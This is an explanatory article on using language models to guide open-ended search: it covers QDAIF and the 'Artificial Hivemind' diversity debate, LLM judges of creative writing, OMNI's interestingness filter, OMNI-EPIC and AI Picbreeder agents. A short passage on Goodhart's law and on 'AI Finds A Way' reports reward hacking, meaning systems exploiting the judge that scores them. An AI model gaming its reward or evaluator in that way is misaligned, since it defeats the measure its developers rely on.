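QDAIF is useful only if a model gives too little variety without it. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues argued that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers, an effect they called an "Artificial Hivemind". They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

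In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim. In their test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, and the rest were spread over many less common images. They found the same pattern in answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, where rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

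Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how the 2025 study measured similarity. It counted two answers as convergent if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.8, and used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. But answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas still passed the threshold. The 2025 study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study has a usable sample of human answers, and people have also long used the metaphor "time is a river".

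Rewording the prompt helped somewhat. Telling the model to be a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread. The strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could sort by idea, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. A weaker form of the premise behind QDAIF therefore still holds. Models give one answer most often and many others rarely, and an archive could be a good way to keep the rare ones when they appear.

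Newer models may not solve this by themselves. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* that the variety of ideas stayed level or sometimes fell as models became larger or more recent. They compared models from the Llama 3 and Vicuna families, which are now old.

### How well do newer models judge creative writing?

Recent studies disagree, partly because the models in them judge different things. Tan and colleagues had several AI agents discuss whether a story was coherent, realistic and complete, and the verdicts were about as accurate as those of individual human annotators. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports 89.9% agreement between an AI judge and people on 100 samples, against 91.6% between people. The judge agreed with people slightly less than they agreed with each other on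 quality, but slightly more on diversity. The diversity result is perhaps because the researchers compared the judge with the combined human verdict, which smooths out individual differences.

Judging originality seems harder. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), an AI judge recognised only 3 of 150 creative texts, and its overall accuracy was 51%, close to chance. The test counted a text as creative only if the judge rated it at least 4 for both logic and originality, and the judge tended to rate originality low. A judge that is too strict could still guide MAP-Elites if it ranked texts correctly, because the algorithm only uses the ratings to pick the better of two similar texts.

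Some evidence suggests that language models can judge writing well enough to guide a search. *LitBench* (2025) found that the strongest general-purpose models were beginning to approach judges trained on creative writing, although its measure of quality depended on Reddit upvotes. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), an AI judge's novelty scores helped predict which passages both experts and ordinary readers preferred. The judge's scores for whether expressions worked in context matched only the ordinary readers' preferences.

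*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports the most worrying result for a search. People and an AI judge rated 100 human stories and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People rated the two groups about equally for creativity, giving the human stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 and the AI stories 3.27. The AI judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. On the human stories, its creativity scores correlated only weakly with people's (0.23), and its surprise scores barely at all (0.01).

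If a judge gives every AI story full marks, a search can't use its scores to choose which story to keep. Tutone and colleagues used a single open model as their judge, so a stronger one might do better. Asking the judge to choose between two stories might also help, since it couldn't give both the top score. But a similar problem appeared three years earlier in QDAIF's human study, where the model's scores stopped matching human ratings at the very top of the scale.

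## Can a language model tell which tasks are interesting to learn next?

QDAIF uses a language model to score finished texts, while OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses one to choose what an AI agent should practise next. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards it gets. A large simulated world may offer unlimited tasks, but most are either far too hard or barely different from something the agent can already do.

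### Learning progress

One way to choose is to favour tasks with high learning progress, meaning those on which the agent's success rate has recently changed. A task that the agent always fails shows no change, and neither does one it has mastered, so most of the practice goes to tasks in between. Zhang and colleagues adapted an existing version of this method, which works as follows:

1. Test the agent on every task at regular intervals. Correct each result for luck by computing (s − r)/(1 − r), where s is the agent's success rate and r is the success rate of random actions.
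2. Update a fast average of the results, giving the newest one a weight of 0.1 and the old average a weight of 0.9.
3. Update a slow average in the same way, but feed it the fast average instead of the newest result, so that it lags behind.
4. Reweight both averages and take the difference between them.

In symbols, learning progress is

LP = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|, where f(p) = (1 − θ)p / (p + θ(1 − 2p))

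With θ set to 0.1, as in the experiments, f(p) simplifies to 9p/(1 + 8p). This magnifies differences between low success rates and shrinks differences between high ones. Learning progress is about 0.19 when the slow average is 0.1 and the fast one is 0.2, but only about 0.015 when they are 0.8 and 0.9. The agent therefore spends more time on skills it has just begun to learn. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, the agent also goes back to tasks it is starting to forget.

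The formula doesn't account for tasks being nearly the same. As an agent gets better at collecting wood, its success rate also rises on every task from "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood". It makes real progress on all of them, so it practices all of them, and adding more versions would take still more time away from other skills.

### The model of interestingness

OMNI keeps the learning-progress weights and adds a filter, which Zhang and colleagues call a model of interestingness. They give a foundation model a list of the tasks the agent does well and prompt it to identify which other tasks are interesting.

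To sort a whole list of tasks, OMNI first labels the one with the highest success rate, perhaps "collect wood", as interesting. It then prompts the model to identify which remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can collect wood, and labels those as boring. Of the tasks left, it labels the one with the highest success rate, perhaps "place table", as interesting and prompts the model again. It repeats this until every task has a label.

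OMNI then multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Here is an illustration with invented weights:

| Task | Weight from learning progress | Label | After the filter | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 2 wood | 0.5 | boring | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Place table | 0.3 | interesting | 0.3 | 0.599 |
| Collect stone | 0.2 | interesting | 0.2 | 0.400 |

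With OMNI, the agent almost never collects two pieces of wood, a task that would otherwise have taken half its time. Tasks labeled boring still have a very small chance of being selected, and OMNI sorts the tasks again after each round of tests, so it can correct a wrong label.

### What the agents learned

Zhang and colleagues tried OMNI in three simulated worlds. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. AI2-THOR is a realistic three-dimensional kitchen.

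The kitchen had no fixed list of tasks to filter, as Crafter and BabyAI did, so GPT-4 invented the tasks. Given the tasks that the agent did well and those it had tried without success, GPT-4 suggested three more that should be both learnable and interesting. It also wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick up the apple. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

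The researchers compared OMNI with learning progress alone and with uniform sampling, which is equally likely to pick any task. The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or at least 60% of the time in AI2-THOR.

| World | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
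| Crafter | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The Crafter list had 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, 90 they considered boring, and 1,023 they treated as impossible for the agent. With OMNI, the agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 with learning progress alone. It also learned more of the boring tasks despite rarely practising them, presumably because an agent that has learned to collect wood well can also complete a boring task such as collecting it twice.

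BabyAI, with a list of 1,364 tasks, was much harder. OMNI doubled the number of tasks learned, but the average success rate was below 1% with every method.

The researchers also wrote an "oracle" filter by hand. It gave full weight to the 15 interesting tasks in Crafter and to single-instruction tasks in BabyAI. OMNI performed almost as well as the oracle in both worlds, and only one comparison between them showed a statistically significant difference.

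### How much judgement did the tasks require?

The near-tie shows that the model could reproduce the researchers' division of the tasks. This was fairly easy in the main Crafter experiment, because all 90 boring tasks were repeats of interesting ones, such as making four stone swords instead of one. The prompt also included three worked examples, each of which labelled as boring a task the agent could already do and repeats of that task. The BabyAI prompt said that recombinations of familiar instructions were not interesting. The model therefore mainly had to spot redundant tasks, using the descriptions or examples of redundancy in the prompts.

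A much simpler method did as well as OMNI on the repeats. Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a program that grouped task descriptions by the similarity of their embeddings and treated a task as boring if its group included one already learned.

The model had a clearer advantage when the researchers added compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", and OMNI did significantly better than the embedding method. An embedding may make such a task look new because its description is longer, but the task teaches little to an agent that can already do both parts. The agent learned 96 tasks with OMNI, 67 with learning progress alone and 101 with the oracle. The oracle was significantly better than OMNI at some points in training.

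Synonyms caused more trouble. GPT-3, the model used in Crafter, labelled "gather wood" as boring for an agent that could already "collect wood", and most people would agree. But the agent received each description as a set of unrelated words, so it had to learn from experience that the two tasks were the same. OMNI's agent learned 307 tasks, barely more than the 302 with learning progress alone, while the oracle, which counted synonyms as interesting, reached 389. When the researchers explained the agent's limitation in the prompt, OMNI reached 393.

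Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that OMNI works when the model has enough information. That is fair, but a person had to notice the problem, and the oracle made it easy to see. In a world too complicated for a hand-built oracle, the same mistake could go unnoticed. The example also shows that a task people find interesting may not be useful to a particular learner. In early trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 changed their labels after analysing the agent's success rates, so a future version of OMNI might be able to correct such mistakes without help.

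The AI2-THOR result is the hardest to interpret because the researchers tested each agent only on tasks that its own method had sampled. The two comparison methods used random combinations of up to ten steps, such as breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and slicing some bread, but the researchers instructed GPT-4 to suggest tasks for OMNI that were neither too hard nor too easy. OMNI's agent may therefore have learned more tasks partly because they were easier. A control that asked GPT-4 for learnable tasks, without mentioning interestingness, would have separated the effect of interestingness from that of easier tasks.

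### Open-endedness with human feedback

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to fail in some way once a system optimises against it, as Goodhart's law predicts. They give the example of a generator trained to produce tasks that the model labels as interesting, which might eventually find uninteresting tasks that still get the label.

OMNI's experiments gave the agent little opportunity to exploit the model that judged which tasks were interesting. In Crafter and BabyAI, the list of tasks never changed, and the agent earned rewards for completing tasks, not for finding interesting ones. QDAIF's search had far more opportunity to exploit its judge, because it kept producing new texts and selecting those with the highest scores. OMNI's good results therefore don't show that its judge would be harder to exploit than QDAIF's.

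*OMNI* proposes open-endedness with human feedback as a remedy but doesn't test it. The idea borrows from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and developers train a model to predict their preferences. Here, people would evaluate the language model's judgements of interestingness, and developers would retrain it on those evaluations as often as necessary. The model would start with what it had learned from human writing, so people would only need to correct it.

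*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Lehman co-authored, collects 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, including many cases of reward hacking. It argues that foundation models have not solved reward hacking and can make it worse.

### OMNI-EPIC and tasks written in code

OMNI could only choose tasks within worlds that people had built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let language models write the worlds as well. Zhang and Clune worked on this system, but Lehman did not. It runs in a loop:

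1. Pick a task from an archive of earlier successes and failures, find the tasks most similar to it, and ask a language model for a new one that is learnable and interesting.
2. Have a language model write the code for the task, including the objects, the rewards and a test for success.
3. Ask a model whether the new task is interesting compared with the most similar tasks in the archive. If not, discard it.
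4. Train a simulated robot on the task, starting from the skills it learned on a similar one.
5. If the robot fails, revise the task and try again a limited number of times. Record the outcome in the archive and return to step 1.

In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the system then combined them into a bridge with both. Robots learned 16 tasks in that run and failed at 6, and the model rejected one task as uninteresting. A longer run of 200 iterations produced tasks with moving targets, levers and objects to retrieve. To save computation, the researchers skipped the training in the longer run and assumed that every task was solvable, so it is evidence that the system can generate varied tasks, but not that robots can learn them.

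Unlike the AI2-THOR experiment, this study had a control without any request for interesting tasks. The full system's tasks filled significantly more cells on a map of embeddings, a measure of variety, though each method had only three runs. It also produced more tasks that counted as new, solvable and interesting. However, a foundation model determined which tasks were interesting, so this comparison has the same weakness as QDAIF's scores, where the search and the evaluation relied on the same sort of judge.

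The tests for success were not fully reliable either. In a study, 50 participants agreed with the tests 72.7% of the time. If a test wrongly reports a success, the archive lists a skill that the robot doesn't have, and later tasks may depend on that skill.

In Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, Jakob Foerster of Oxford objects that such systems aren't truly open-ended, because their language models learned from human data and no longer change. Julian Togelius of New York University calls language models "super normie", but thinks this may help them find things that are "novel but not too novel". Clune hopes that a growing archive will eventually lead a system away from human ideas. Faldor and colleagues think this is possible but leave it to future research. They also can't rule out that some of their environments resemble the training data.

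Another approach is to measure surprise instead of what people find interesting, which nobody can define precisely. In automated science, a program can prompt a language model to estimate how likely a hypothesis is, run an experiment, and prompt it again with the results included. The size of the change in the model's estimate is called Bayesian surprise. Surprise isn't the same as interestingness, though. A result can be surprising only because the model had little information about the subject, and a surprising fact can still be trivial.

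### AI agents on Picbreeder

OMNI's prompts include a rough description of what makes a task interesting. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, wanted to see what AI agents would choose without a goal or a definition of "interesting". For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, they rebuilt Picbreeder, the website where people bred images by clicking on ones they liked, and replaced the people with models that can interpret pictures.

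An agent starts from an image in a shared archive or from random images. It picks one or more parents, sees 15 images in the next generation, and picks again. After 20 generations it publishes one image with a title. The researchers fixed the number of generations because agents that could choose when to stop published almost immediately.

The table below compares several versions of the experiment. Spread measures how far apart the images in an archive are, either in appearance or in what their captions describe. The last column measures how well the archive covers 1,824 kinds of familiar object. Higher is better in every column.

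| Who chose the images | Visual spread | Spread of meaning | Match to familiar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| Agents, with 25% random choices | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.088 |
| Random choices only | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.082 |
| Agents with 1,000 different personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |

The agents' choices made the images more recognisable, but hardly more varied than random choices did. Some randomness helped, and so did giving agents different personalities through their prompts, although the personalities also added more vague and noisy images to the archive. Agents that could see one earlier step did better than those that saw none, but with ten earlier steps the visual spread fell to 0.512.

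Earle and colleagues also traced how people and agents each arrived at a picture of a car. People went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The agents went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car, so most of their steps were already related to cars. This is only one pair of examples, but it fits the general pattern in Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, which reports that agents kept returning to similar images and refining ideas that people would have left behind. When the agents had varied personalities, some runs matched or came close to the human archive in the range of things they depicted.

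Another result was encouraging for the argument about fractured representations. When the researchers altered the network behind a skull that the agents had bred, the picture changed more smoothly than one from a network trained directly by gradient descent, though less cleanly than the skull that people had bred. Breeding may therefore bring some of the benefit even when AI makes the selections.

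### Comparing models with experts

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model's judgments of what is interesting match those of experts. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) does this for mathematics. It uses Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs, and looks at which theorems mathematicians have marked as main results, listed as important or named.

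A language model from 2024 rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem, based on its statement without its name. Given a theorem that contributors had marked as a main result and an unmarked one from the same field, the model ranked the marked one higher 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dividing the length of the proof by the length of the statement gave 69%. But a weighted combination of simple features, such as those lengths and the range of fields the proof draws on, reached 78%, and adding the model's rating raised this to 81%.

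These results support part of OMNI's premise, since the model had learned some of mathematicians' taste without being trained on their selections. They also suggest that human feedback could improve the model, because the combination of features weighted using those selections captured things the model missed. However, all the theorems already had proofs, whereas an agent choosing what to learn or investigate has to judge before it knows how the work will turn out.

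Research proposals are closer to that situation, and models do worse on them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests how well models propose ideas, rather than how well they choose between them. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote proposals, which the researchers compared with what the same fields published in 2026. The proposals covered similar tasks and methods but rarely matched the concrete approaches people pursued. In blinded reviews, experts were most critical of proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, so the most unusual ideas were generally weaker, not overlooked opportunities.

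Lehman's current team is working on the same problem. In September 2026, Lila Sciences announced that the team would release a set of papers that autumn, along with a white paper whose topics include judging how interesting ideas are. None of them appeared to be public by early December.
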